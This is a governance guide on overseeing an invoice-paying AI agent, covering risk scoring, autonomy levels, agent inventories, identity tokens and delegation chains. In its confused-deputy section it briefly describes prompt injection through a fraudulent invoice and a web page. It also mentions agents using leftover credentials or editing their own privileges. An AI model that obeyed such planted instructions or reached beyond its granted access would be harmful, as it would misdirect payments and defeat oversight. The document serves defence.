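The third method scores single actions and can run while the agent is working. In Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, a language model scores an action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy, consent and reversibility, in each context that applies, and people can correct the scores. The gamma score is a weighted sum:

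γ = Σ u(d) × [ Σ p(c|d) × s(c,d) ]

Here s(c,d) is the score on dimension *d* in context *c*, p(c|d) is that context's weight within the dimension, and u(d) is the dimension's weight. Dividing γ by the sum of the dimension weights and multiplying by 100 puts it on a scale from 0 to 100. With the sample thresholds, software approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those from 30 to 60, and passes anything higher to a human.

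None of the three methods has been tested to see whether higher scores go with more harm. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 invented agents, but they used the risk scores as inputs and tested how one agent's failure spreads to others and whether their monitor notices drift. ARC includes illustrative profiles of seven types of agent. Satta Chiris and Mishra work through one case, a web agent about to submit a sign-up form. It scores 58 and has to confirm the user's email address before submitting. They list fewer unintended registrations as a benefit but give no count.

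### Multiplied ranks and averaged disasters

The autonomy and impact scales are ordinal, meaning that they rank agents without measuring the distance between them. Autonomy 4 is more than autonomy 2, but multiplying the two scores treats it as exactly twice as much, which the scale doesn't establish. An agent with impact 8 and autonomy 2 therefore ties with one with impact 4 and autonomy 4, at 16. If Narayanan and Nagaraj had numbered their five autonomy levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, in the same order, the second agent would score twice as high as the first.

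Multiplication also limits agents at autonomy 1, where every action needs approval, to a score of at most 14, whatever their impact and tools. All of these agents therefore fall in the lowest tier and get the lightest tests, which is reasonable only if the person approving their actions catches the errors.

The weights are judgements too. Narayanan and Nagaraj call the cap on the tool score a design parameter that a real organisation would calibrate against its own data. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest giving 50% of the weight to universal dimensions, 40% to industry-specific ones and 10% to action-specific ones. With that split, an action with the worst possible score on every action-specific dimension and zero on the rest would get 10 out of 100.

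The most serious problem is that an average can hide a severe risk. Suppose the invoice agent tries to change a supplier's bank details, and AURA scores the action on five equally weighted dimensions. The action gets 1.0 for irreversibility and 0.1 on each of the other four. The average is 0.28, so the gamma score is 28 and the action goes through automatically. Satta Chiris and Mishra added a measure of risk concentration for such cases, which here comes to 72 out of 100. They advise reviewing the outlier when the score is low but the variance is high. But the sample thresholds use only the average, so a company would have to add the concentration check to its approval rule.

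ARC uses a simpler rule, a veto, under which no number of low scores can offset a 3. To the objection that this is too restrictive, ARC responds that early warnings lead developers to build guardrails that help a product last. That is plausible, but a veto on whole agents doesn't distinguish much between them. Four of the seven sample profiles are High and none is Low. A veto also depends on correct scoring. The sample transaction agent, which executes purchases and payments, gets 1 for action authority, the score the rubric reserves for read-only or advisory systems. The rubric's wording seems to require a 3, which would make the agent High instead of Medium. ARC lists subjective scoring among its limitations.

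A veto on kinds of action seems better to me than an average or a veto on the agent, but it needs an exception based on the size of the possible loss. If a person had to approve every irreversible action, the invoice agent could not pay anyone on its own. The department could instead require approval for any irreversible action unless software caps the possible loss, per payment and per day, at amounts the company has agreed to bear. A $600 payment would then need no approval, but a change of bank details still would, because nothing caps the payments that would follow it.

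### Setting the level

The department cannot set the permitted level from a score alone, partly because autonomy is one of the score's inputs. It has to propose a level, score the agent at that level and decide whether it can accept the result. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar process, in which reviewers start from the highest level the agent's capability permits and ask whether the risk is acceptable there. If it isn't, they consider a lower level. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the lowest level, the company should redesign the application before deploying it.

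The formula from *Recursive Governance* puts the invoice agent in Tier 2 whether nobody reviews routine payments (a score of 21.6) or someone reviews the log every day (17.4). The department therefore can't use the tier to choose between these options and has to decide for itself whether a daily review is worth the clerk's time. The scores are most useful for identifying which of a large number of agents need a close look. For a single agent, the table of tools and the veto are probably more useful.

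The finance manager should then sign a specific statement of the remaining risk, for example that the agent may make some wrong payments of up to $1,000 each and that the company accepts losses up to a stated monthly total. A committee or a scoring model can advise, but it is hard to hold either responsible afterwards. The review date should depend on how quickly useful evidence will arrive, which can be calculated.

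### What an error-free record supports

Suppose the agent has made 300 payments and careful checks found no errors. Let *p* be its true error rate. If the payments are independent, the chance of *n* correct payments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

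With 300 clean payments, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. At 2,000 invoices a month, the agent's record is compatible with up to 20 wrong payments a month. At $1,000 each, the company would lose up to $20,000 a month if it recovered nothing. To support a claim that the error rate is below 0.1%, or two wrong payments a month, the department needs about 3,000 clean payments. Collecting 300 payments takes little more than three working days and collecting 3,000 takes six weeks, so a review after six weeks would be sensible. If one payment is wrong, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of payments, and the same claim needs roughly 4,700 payments.

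The bound also assumes that the checks catch every error. If they catch only half, the bound doubles, and 300 payments with no detected errors support only the claim that the error rate is below 2%. Similar payments also provide less evidence than varied ones, because 300 invoices from the same supplier in the same format are closer to one test repeated than to 300 separate tests.

Rare actions are harder to judge by the agent's record. If suppliers ask to change their bank details ten times a month, it takes two and a half years to collect 300 requests and 25 years to collect 3,000. That is too long to wait, so the company has to keep requiring approval for this action unless it finds another way to limit the damage from a mistake.

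All of this treats future payments as more of the same, and several ordinary events make that false:

- A new model version is a different system, even if it is better on average. The old record shows how the old version behaved.
- A new tool allows actions that never occurred in the sample. Three thousand correct payments contain no information about how the agent would use an email tool.
- An adversary chooses the inputs. A fraudster who finds one fake invoice that works will send more of them, so the error rate under attack could be close to 100% for that kind of invoice after months without an error.

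Narayanan and Nagaraj require that when the provider changes the underlying model, the organisation suspends the agent until it passes validation again. They allow no waiver for the top two tiers. An unregistered change to the agent's standing instructions also suspends it. A model update could therefore stop the company's payments on a day the provider chose. The department can reduce the disruption by testing the new version on old invoices with known correct outcomes before switching. If the new version made no errors on 3,000 of them, the 0.1% bound would hold again for similar invoices, but not for new kinds of fraud.

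### Promotion and demotion

Promotion means raising the permitted level for a kind of action, and demotion means lowering it. The invoice agent could start at what Zeltser calls Supervised, with a clerk approving each payment. Each payment the clerk correctly rejects counts as an error, so the department can collect its 3,000 trials before the agent pays alone. If the record is clean, the finance manager can move payments up to $1,000 to Conditional, where the agent acts alone within limits, and leave everything else unchanged. Raising the cap later would be another promotion and would need its own evidence, since larger invoices may be more complicated and attract more fraud.

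Satta Chiris and Mishra let software raise an agent's permitted level in some cases. In their sign-up example, if the user consistently approves the agent's requests, the agent can complete later low-risk sign-ups without asking. This saves effort, but automation bias makes a run of approvals weak evidence. For payments, the evidence should come from checks against bank statements and orders, and a person should sign off on any increase in the agent's level.

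Demotion should be quicker than promotion and need less evidence. If the department demotes a sound agent, it loses some staff time, but if it leaves a faulty one in place for a week, it could make several hundred bad payments. Triggers can include a wrong payment above an agreed size, a new model version or tool, and drift in the agent's behaviour. ARC also lists a change in the data the agent can access as a reason to reassess it. At ExxonMobil, reviewers can lower a system's permitted level without reassessing its capability, which removes one cause of delay.

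Demoting an agent also requires staff. If the invoice agent drops back to Supervised, someone has to approve about 95 payments a day, which takes almost five hours at three minutes each. A department that has moved its clerks elsewhere will be reluctant to demote the agent even when it should, so the demotion plan has to specify who would do the work.

### Staged deployments so far

The updated Singapore framework includes a case from Dayos, a business software company that replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how severe a mistake would be, how easily it could be reversed and whether human review was realistic. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, instead introduced its coding assistants in stages, according to law firm Rajah & Tann's summary, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. The table lists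 what ExxonMobil's two systems may do.

| Deployment | What the agent may do | What it may not do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dayos, 60% of tickets | Resolve password resets, access requests and status questions | No engineer involved; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| Dayos, 30% | Diagnose faults and propose fixes | Carry out a fix before an engineer approves it |
| Dayos, 10% | Nothing | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions |
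| GovTech, first phase | Help GovTech's own staff with code on low-risk systems | Use external tools |
| ExxonMobil, data repair | Find gaps, diagnose causes, run repairs under supervision | Take consequential actions without approval |
| ExxonMobil, field reports | Search, analyse and recommend | Make any consequential decision or act on physical or production systems |

The ExxonMobil cases show that evidence other than a score can justify a level. In the data repair system, staff can check the results against the original sensor data and reverse the repairs, and each sub-agent reasons in only three or four steps. Zheng and colleagues consider an advisory version equally workable, and suggest that an organisation could start with it and move up as it gets better at rolling back changes. For the field reports, staff have no independent record to check the conclusions against. Individual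 tasks could still move to a higher level if they are reversible and software can verify them.

GovTech used its first phase to build central logging, monitoring and a safe way to connect approved external tools, and it tested its guardrails with simulated attacks. Rajah & Tann report that GovTech also fixed technical problems and reduced the mental load on the people approving actions. These are good reasons to start small, and they concern the organisation's readiness at least as much as the agent's accuracy. Rajah & Tann's account does not include a threshold for moving to the next phase.

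Dayos's tiers are clear, but I am not sure they are all correct. It treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible and has the user who made the request confirm the solution. If that user is an impostor, the confirmation is worthless, and resetting the password again won't recover any data the impostor has copied. Dayos puts permission changes in the tier that the agent may not touch, although granting an access request can also change permissions.

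Dayos reports a 45-day replacement of the old system and savings of $121,000 a year in licences, but no error rate for any tier. Zheng and colleagues don't give error rates for their two systems either. These cases show that companies can run agents at different levels for different work, but not yet how often the agents go wrong at each level. Dayos may already have the data to work this out in its biweekly audits. If reviewers had checked 300 representative tickets from the automated tier and found no errors, the company could claim an error rate below 1% for that tier.

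## What belongs in an inventory of agents?

The finance department's permitted levels are useful only if staff can look them up, along with the agent they apply to and the person accountable for it. The inventory described in GOVERN 1.6 therefore needs an entry for each agent, though many organisations would list models or applications instead. Suppose the company uses one language model in the invoice agent, a help desk agent and a tool that summarises contracts. An entry reading "language model, approved" doesn't show that only the invoice agent can make payments. An entry for the accounts payable application would also be inadequate, because it would combine the invoice agent with two sub-agents that have different tools.

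Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may run for only minutes, act for several people within one task and hand work to sub-agents with permissions derived from its own. An inventory entry therefore has to describe a specific combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions.

### The record for the invoice agent

No standard set of fields exists yet. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the February concept paper, asked what metadata is essential for an agent. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In the meantime, the finance department could use a record like this:

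| Field | Question | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent did this? | fin-invoice-01, an account that nobody else uses |
| Business owner | Who accepts the risk? | Finance manager |
| Technical owner | Who can repair or change it? | Lead engineer, finance systems |
| Purpose | What job did the company approve? | Match supplier invoices to orders and pay those up to $1,000 |
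| Model and prompt version | Has it changed since its last tests? | Provider's dated model version; instructions, version 14 |
| Tools | What can it read or change? | Read invoice, look up order, look up supplier, add note, request record change, pay |
| Credentials | What must staff revoke to cut it off? | One-hour tokens for the accounts database and the payment service |
| Data | What could it leak or corrupt? | Invoices, orders, supplier file with bank details |
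| Memory | What does it carry from one task to the next? | Notes on suppliers' invoice formats, for 90 days |
| Permitted level | What may it do alone? | Matching and notes: Independent. Payments up to $1,000: Conditional. Bank details: Supervised. Larger payments: Advisory |
| Allowed delegations | Which agents may it give work to? | Document reader and record checker; neither may pay or delegate further |
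| Log location | Where is the evidence? | Finance log archive, outside the agent's own storage |
| Review date | When does this approval lapse? | Six weeks after launch, or sooner if the model, tools or instructions change |
| Shutdown method | How does someone stop it? | Stop all three agents, revoke both tokens, hold unsent payments |

The finance manager can judge whether a $600 payment was correct but probably can't revoke a token, while the engineer can revoke the token but probably can't judge the payment. The *Agentic AI Reference Architecture* from Entrust, a company that sells identity products, recommends naming both owners when the agent first gets its identity and confirming them periodically. Without periodic confirmation, the record may still name a manager who has since left.

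Many people need to read the inventory, so the credentials field should identify each token but never contain it. If software uses an agent's record to decide what the agent may do, the agent should not be able to edit that record. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, guidance from CISA and its partners similarly says that organisations should prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. The guidance also recommends a registry of trusted third-party components, which could supply the approved values for the tools field.

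The version field is probably the first to go out of date. If an engineer edits the agent's instructions, the record is wrong until somebody updates it. The software that deploys the agent can avoid this by recording versions, tools and credentials automatically, which leaves people to supply the purpose, the owners and the autonomy level.

Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a stricter approach, in which each agent would get a short-lived identity bound to verifiable claims, such as a signature of its current code and model. Other systems would check those claims whenever the agent performed a critical operation. A payment service could then refuse a payment from an agent whose code no longer matched the approved version. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't sign the model itself, so it would have to trust the provider's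 version name. A valid signature also shows only that the agent is the one the company approved, so it wouldn't catch that agent's mistakes.

Fourteen fields are too many for some agents. *Machine Identity Management*, from the technology consultancy SPR, advises against forcing every agent into one schema. Half the fields could be enough for an agent that only summarises meeting notes, though it would still need an owner and an off switch.

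### Sub-agents that exist for seconds

If the invoice agent starts a new document reader and a new record checker for each invoice, it creates 4,000 sub-agents a month. Nobody could review a separate record for each one. But the company can't ignore the sub-agents, because a compromised agent with few permissions can affect a more powerful one that uses its output. Reed Smith highlights this risk from the CISA guidance.

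The usual solution is to record the approved design separately from each running copy. SPR describes this as one option, and Entrust recommends a template for each class of agent plus a unique identity for each instance. The company's inventory would contain one reviewed entry for the document reader, with its purpose, owners, tools and maximum permissions. Each running copy would add one line to an automatic register, such as "reader-8841, document reader version 6, parent fin-invoice-01, invoice 20731, 09:14:02 to 09:14:09". Anyone who later finds a misread amount can follow that line to the template, which lists the owners. If version 6 turns out to be faulty, a search of the register lists every invoice it handled.

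Templates work less well when the parent agent writes new instructions for each sub-agent. The company can still decide in advance which tools and data the sub-agent may use, but it can't approve the purpose in advance. The register therefore also has to store the generated instructions, and the template should probably allow only read access. The inventory records which delegations the company allows, not how permissions pass from parent to sub-agent.

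### Why a shared account defeats attribution

A service account is a login that belongs to software instead of a person. Reusing an existing one is often the quickest way to get an agent running. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that a hurried team connects this way, with broad permissions and no named sponsor. Two weeks later, auditors find orders beyond its authority and changed supplier bank details, and the evidence is a mix of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs.

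Suppose the invoice agent, the record checker and a nightly import program all log in as "svc-finance", and a supplier's bank details change at 02:10. The database log shows only that svc-finance made the change, so any of the three could be responsible. Staff could compare the time with the programs' own logs, but this fails if two of them were busy at that minute or if one keeps poor logs. Staff also can't suspend only the program they suspect, because blocking the account stops all three, as SPR also points out.

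Lending the agent a clerk's login is worse. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that when an agent uses a person's credentials, audit logs cannot show which of them acted. The clerk could be blamed for a payment the agent made, or could blame the agent for the clerk's own payment.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 27, 2026 by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, treats this as the first of several old security mistakes that companies are repeating with agents. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. Three of its other points bear directly on the inventory:

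- A fixed API key (a password for software) doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who obtains the key can make the same calls. People often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.
- Short-lived agents need credentials that are equally short-lived. A token that outlasts its document reader by a year is a way in that nobody is watching.
- Agents that run on an employee's own machine under the employee's account make a central identity repository hard to maintain.

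Fisher and Galluzzo argue that much of the remedy already exists. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting software limited access, can supply tokens that are narrow in scope and valid for only one service. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession requires the caller to prove that it holds a private key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. A reader of the post objected that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access, and this objection applies to the duplicate payment.

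The second post in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), published on October 27, covers the design of the identity systems. These blog posts are not binding, though NIST plans formal publications from the same project. Technical standards are also unfinished. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the question recurred at the latest San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan also asks what identification means for the people on whose behalf agents act. If the company ties an agent to one clerk, the agent's history is also a record of the clerk's working day, and the company should decide who may read it.

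### Registration before credentials

The most reliable way to get agents onto the list is to make the list a condition of access. In Infosys's architecture, registration comes first. The entry states the agent's purpose, owner, permitted tools and risk tier, and a human decides whether to admit it. For the invoice agent, the sequence could be:

1. The engineer submits the record.
2. The finance manager and a risk officer approve the level for each kind of action.
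3. The identity system creates fin-invoice-01 and issues tokens only for the tools in the record.
4. The tokens expire every hour, and the system renews them only while the record is current.

The last step helps enforce the review date, but payments stop if the manager forgets it. A warning two weeks ahead would be sensible.

Registration controls only access that goes through the company's identity system. An employee can still buy an outside service with a credit card, or let an agent work in a browser where they are already logged in. Employees are more likely to do this if approval takes six weeks. Fisher and Galluzzo make a similar point about consumers, for whom the "secure path" must also be the "easy path". A company could register read-only agents with a short form and keep the full process for agents that can send, spend or delete.

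### Finding agents that nobody registered

WorkOS, which sells identity software, advises companies to start with the service accounts, API keys and certificates they already have and work out which agents run on them. Other traces are useful too, and each search has its own blind spots:

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity systems | Agents with their own accounts, keys or certificates | Agents that use a person's login; agents with accounts only at an outside provider |
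| Network and tool-server traffic | Calls to model providers; unusual callers at the company's databases | Agents that resemble a person's browser; agents on a vendor's servers that never touch the network |
| Spending records | Subscriptions and model usage charges | Free tools; agents inside software the company already pays for; the number of agents behind one bill |
| Software scans | Agent programs, configuration files and exposed keys on laptops and servers | Personal devices; hosted agents; whether an installed program ever runs |

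Traffic searches can miss agents because many are hard to identify from their web requests. The AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) covers 30 products, and only seven have developers who publish both a stable browser label and the network addresses a website would need to verify it. Six use labels like those of the Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, so their traffic resembles a human's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically. Tool servers may be a better place to watch, since 20 of the 30 products support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A company that routes those connections through its own server can log every caller, but proprietary connectors bypass that server.

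Two searches together give a rough estimate of how many agents are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose the identity search finds 40 agents and the traffic search finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The traffic search found 24 of the 40 that the company already knew about, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all agents, its 30 imply a total of 50:

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

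The two lists contain 46 different agents, so about four are on neither list. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an agent's chance of being on the other. Real searches miss some of the same agents, such as the one in an employee's browser, so the true number is likely higher.

There is little evidence on how complete real inventories are. A McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, cited by Staufer and colleagues, found that 62% were at least experimenting with agents, but it measured adoption, not how many of those agents were inventoried. The US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that agencies had no unified system for establishing agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Percentages of "unknown" or "shadow" agents are especially doubtful, because survey respondents can't count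 agents they don't know about. They can only guess, and a sponsor that sells discovery software benefits from a high figure.

### What a buyer can record about a bought agent

If the company had bought its invoice agent, the vendor would know the answers to several of the fourteen questions. The AI Agent Index is the best evidence of what vendors make public. The 2025 edition, which is still the current one according to the index's website, describes products as of December 31, 2025.

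Staufer and colleagues chose the 30 products from 95 candidates and filled in 45 fields for each. Seven experts each filled in particular fields for all the products, and at least one other annotator reviewed each entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% responded, and four of the 30 made substantive comments.

They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%, which sounds tolerable. But the gaps are concentrated in safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. For enterprise products, the kind a finance department would buy, the figure was 69 of 104. The index also shows which parts of the company's own record would be hard to complete:

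- Model version: nine products explicitly let customers choose among model providers. HubSpot's Breeze selects a model automatically, so its customers may not know which one handled a given task.
- Logs: ten products provide detailed records of the agent's actions. Twelve offer no usage monitoring at all, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit.
- Shutdown: developers of 20 products document a way to pause or stop the agent, while four products that act autonomously have no documented stop option. On some enterprise platforms the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.
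- Test results: developers of 25 products disclose no internal safety results, and for 23 there is no information on outside testing.

These are gaps in public documents, and a customer may get more information under contract. The products have had almost a year to change, and the index excludes specialised agents, so it would not cover a dedicated invoice product. A buyer should still expect to have to ask, and the finance department could send the vendor the empty fields as questions before it signs. It could also copy the index's distinction between "None" and "None found", so that its records separate a vendor that has confirmed there is no stop button from one that hasn't replied.

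### Retiring an agent

An agent that has stopped working can still have valid keys, stored data and other systems that rely on it. Staff retiring an agent should first find those systems. The invoice agent's allowed delegations field lists only the agents it may call, so staff have to search the other agents' records to find those that may call it. They should also check at least a full quarter of tool-server logs for programs that read its output, because a shorter search could miss a report that runs every three months.

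Once those systems have a replacement, staff can stop new work, finish or hand back open invoices, and revoke the agent's credentials. Deleting the agent's software doesn't revoke them. Even revocation may not take effect at once, because some services check a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the system that issued it. Those services accept a revoked token until it expires, which could take up to 90 days for a 90-day token. NIST and CISA have finalised recommendations for federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens securely (Jadhav, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, 2026). Leftover credentials are more dangerous in a company with many agents because, as Fisher and Galluzzo warn, an agent may find them and use them to gain access it should not have. After revocation, someone should try the old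 credentials and confirm that every service rejects them.

The company should decide separately whether to keep the agent's memory. The invoice agent's notes may include suppliers' bank details, which the company should not keep without a reason. Copying the notes into the replacement would also copy any false notes and any instructions that a fraudster planted in an invoice, so the new agent should start without the old notes unless someone can check them. When the company deletes the notes, it also needs to delete any backups and have the model provider delete its copies.

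The company should keep the logs for as long as tax, audit and contract rules require. If a supplier disputes a payment a year later, the company will need its inventory record for the agent, including the agent's versions and permissions on the day of the payment, to interpret the log. Staff should therefore mark the record as retired instead of deleting it, and never give the name fin-invoice-01 to another agent.

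## How is authority traced when agents delegate?

The inventory lists the agents to which the invoice agent may give work, but not on whose authority a particular lookup or payment took place. For that the company needs the delegation path, the chain of grants behind the action. Suppose a clerk in accounts payable may pay bills of up to $5,000. The clerk authorises the invoice agent to pay up to $1,000, and the agent gives its record checker read-only access to orders and supplier files. When the record checker looks up a supplier, the path is:

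clerk → invoice agent → record checker → supplier file

If the record checker opens files it had no reason to read, staff can trace its access back to the agent that granted it and to the clerk who authorised that agent.

### Delegation and impersonation

Under delegation, the agent acts for the clerk, and the services it uses can identify both. Under impersonation, the agent appears to be the clerk. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a pre-draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, illustrates impersonation with a nightclub that admits anyone who knows a member's secret code. A member can share the code with a friend, but then the club can't tell which of them came in, and the member can't shut the friend out without changing the code for both. A grant counts as delegation only if the giver can revoke it separately and attribute its use to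 the receiver.

An invoice agent that borrows the clerk's login fails both tests, and the logs can mislead investigators after an attack. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes a web page that tricks an agent into exporting a customer list at 2 a.m. The security log shows only an employee running a legitimate export.

### Authority may only shrink

At each step of a path, the receiver may get all or part of the giver's authority but never more. Security engineers call this attenuation. If G₁ is the set of actions the company allows the clerk, G₂ the set the clerk grants the agent, and so on, the last agent's effective authority is the intersection of all the grants:

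E = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

An action is in E only if every grant on the path includes it. Suppose an engineer sets up the record checker with a login that can also edit supplier records:

| | Read orders and supplier files | Pay | Edit supplier records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's authority | Yes | Up to $5,000 | No |
| Clerk's grant to invoice agent | Yes | Up to $1,000 | No |
| Agent's grant to record checker, with the mistake | Yes | No | Yes |
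| Record checker's effective authority | Yes | No | No |

The mistake does no harm if the database applies the intersection, but if it checks only the record checker's login, the edit goes through. The company's permitted level is also part of the intersection, so a clerk who tried to let the agent pay $3,000 would still get an agent that can pay only $1,000.

An intersection alone cannot enforce a limit on a total. Suppose an agent may pay out $10,000 a day and passes that right to three payment sub-agents. Each sub-agent's limit is no larger than its parent's, but together they could pay out $30,000. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) prevents this by reserving part of the shared limit before it issues a credential, and each credential is valid for only one transaction. Each time somebody relies on the agent's authority, the protocol also checks that authority against the same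 record that governs human staff. If the company cut the clerk's limit to $800 at noon, the agent's limit would drop to $800 as well.

### How tokens carry the path

Most implementations use tokens, which are short-lived credentials that state what their holder may do. RFC 8693, an extension to OAuth that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in January 2020, defines a way to exchange one token for another. The new token can contain two identities: "sub" for the person who delegated and "act" for whoever is acting. For a supplier lookup, the exchange could work like this:

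1. The clerk logs in and approves the invoice agent. An authorisation server, the software that issues tokens, gives the agent a token for lookups and for payments up to $1,000.
2. The agent sends the server that token with proof of the record checker's identity, and asks for a token that only reads supplier files.
3. The server checks the request against its policy and issues a five-minute token. "Sub" is the clerk and "act" is the record checker, with the invoice agent nested inside as the previous actor.
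4. The supplier database checks the signature, expiry time and scope, then logs all three names.

The nested names are useful to an investigator but don't restrict anything. Under RFC 8693, a service bases access decisions on the token's main contents and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as information only. The exchange itself also doesn't guarantee that authority shrinks. A server with a faulty policy can issue the record checker a broader token than the agent had, and the database cannot detect this. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an August IETF draft, likewise criticizes ordinary tokens in general because often only the issuer's policy stops a later step from having more authority than an earlier one.

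That may be acceptable inside one company, which has to trust its own server anyway, but it is a bigger problem when the next agent belongs to a supplier or a bank. Bucci and colleagues describe an alternative in which each request carries the whole chain of grants, so the receiving service can check every link itself. This makes requests and the software that verifies them more complicated.

Other extensions make the grants more precise. NIST's August blog post by Fisher and Galluzzo points to Rich Authorization Requests, which can express a detailed permission such as "up to $1,000, to suppliers on file", where an older token might specify only "payments". It also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would pass the context of the original authorisation along a chain of calls and help narrow it at each step.

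### A delegation token signed by the user

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding agents to OpenID Connect, the login system behind many "sign in with" buttons. The user logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there and then issues a delegation. The scheme uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the one that ordinary logins already use.
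- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and sets out the agent's scope and the conditions under which the grant is valid, such as an expiry time.

A service that trusts the identity provider can check all three before it allows access. The signature is evidence that the user knowingly delegated authority, which a token from the company's server alone doesn't provide. The agent-ID token also lets a service adapt to the agent. In one of the paper's examples, a text-only agent logs in to a medical portal as a physician and produces a diagnosis without the specialist's video assessment. If the portal had received information that the agent couldn't process video, it could have requested a human review.

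The scope is harder to write than the token. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks ("pay routine invoices") from limits on resources ("read the supplier file"), and argue that enforcement should rely on resource limits because ordinary software can check them without interpreting language. The user can still write the request in plain words, which a language model translates into formal rules for the user to correct and approve. In the clerk's instruction "pay normal invoices under $1,000", the amount would be easy to translate, but somebody would have to decide what "normal" means. South and colleagues leave evaluating how reliably models translate such requests to future work, so the scheme depends on the clerk's review.

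### Standards still under discussion

The IETF's OAuth group met online several times in September to examine whether long-standing assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that the proposals before the group are at different stages and that discussing them doesn't make them standards. According to Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, two independent proposals are both called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, and the other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. A company whose vendor promises "AAuth support" should ask which proposal the vendor means.

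Tracing delegation across organisations is at an earlier stage. In May, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on the subject (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). Existing logs and authorisation systems each record part of what happened, but no common method links a user's intent, the delegation chain and the resulting action. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from the same month, aims to make it possible to reconstruct the full chain even if the delegation changes along the way.

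The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on July 6, but in November it held a "birds of a feather" session at IETF 127 in San Francisco. The IETF uses these sessions to gauge whether a topic is ready for a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and proposed charter. Companies that want to trace delegation today therefore have to design their own records, which other companies' software probably won't be able to interpret.

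A common format would also have to handle links that don't use OAuth. Sweeney, an engineer who replied to the proposal on an IETF mailing list, asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses a cookie or an API key. If the invoice agent fetches bills from a supplier's website with a shared password, the website can't connect the download to the clerk, whatever tokens the company uses internally.

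Better tracing also reduces privacy. In Flanagan's example, a person asks an agent for a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs to know that the agent is allowed to book, but not why the person needs that flight. The full chain of delegation may not have to be visible to everyone. In the scheme Bucci and colleagues describe, each party needs to know only whom it delegated to. The bank could hold the company responsible for a payment, and the company could identify the clerk internally.

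### The confused deputy

A program becomes a confused deputy when someone induces it to use legitimate permissions that they themselves lack. Bucci and colleagues give the classic example of a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable file. It runs with Bob's permissions, which allow it to write to a billing log. Alice may only read that log, but she can tell the compiler where to put its output. When she names the billing log, the compiler uses Bob's permissions to overwrite the records.

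The invoice agent is vulnerable in the same way. A fraudster has no access to the company's bank account but can email an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay $900 to a new account. If the agent obeys, it uses the clerk's authority on the fraudster's behalf. Every token is genuine and unexpired, and $900 is under the limit. The chain shows that the clerk let the agent make payments of this size, but not that the clerk wanted this one. The duplicate payment of $600 involves no attacker, but it would leave an equally valid chain.

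The flaw is that one party supplies the permission and another chooses what to use it on. The usual remedy is to tie the two together. Alice's request would have to include her own permission to write to the named file, and she has none for the billing log. For the invoice agent, the payment service could require a single-use grant for one purchase order, with the supplier's account taken from the company's own file. The PDF's contents could then no longer determine which account is paid. The PDF could still contain an inflated amount, so the grant should cap the payment at the order's unpaid balance. The cap would also block the duplicate, provided the first payment had left nothing unpaid on the order.

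Some payment protocols bind the user's approval to a specific transaction. According to *Provable Authority*, users of Google's Agent Payments Protocol sign a mandate tied to the transaction's contents. If the clerk signed one for a $4,000 bill, the agent could not use it for a different bill. A signed mandate is much better evidence of intent than a general grant, though the clerk may sign without reading it. The company doesn't want to use mandates for all 2,000 invoices because the clerk would have to approve each one again.

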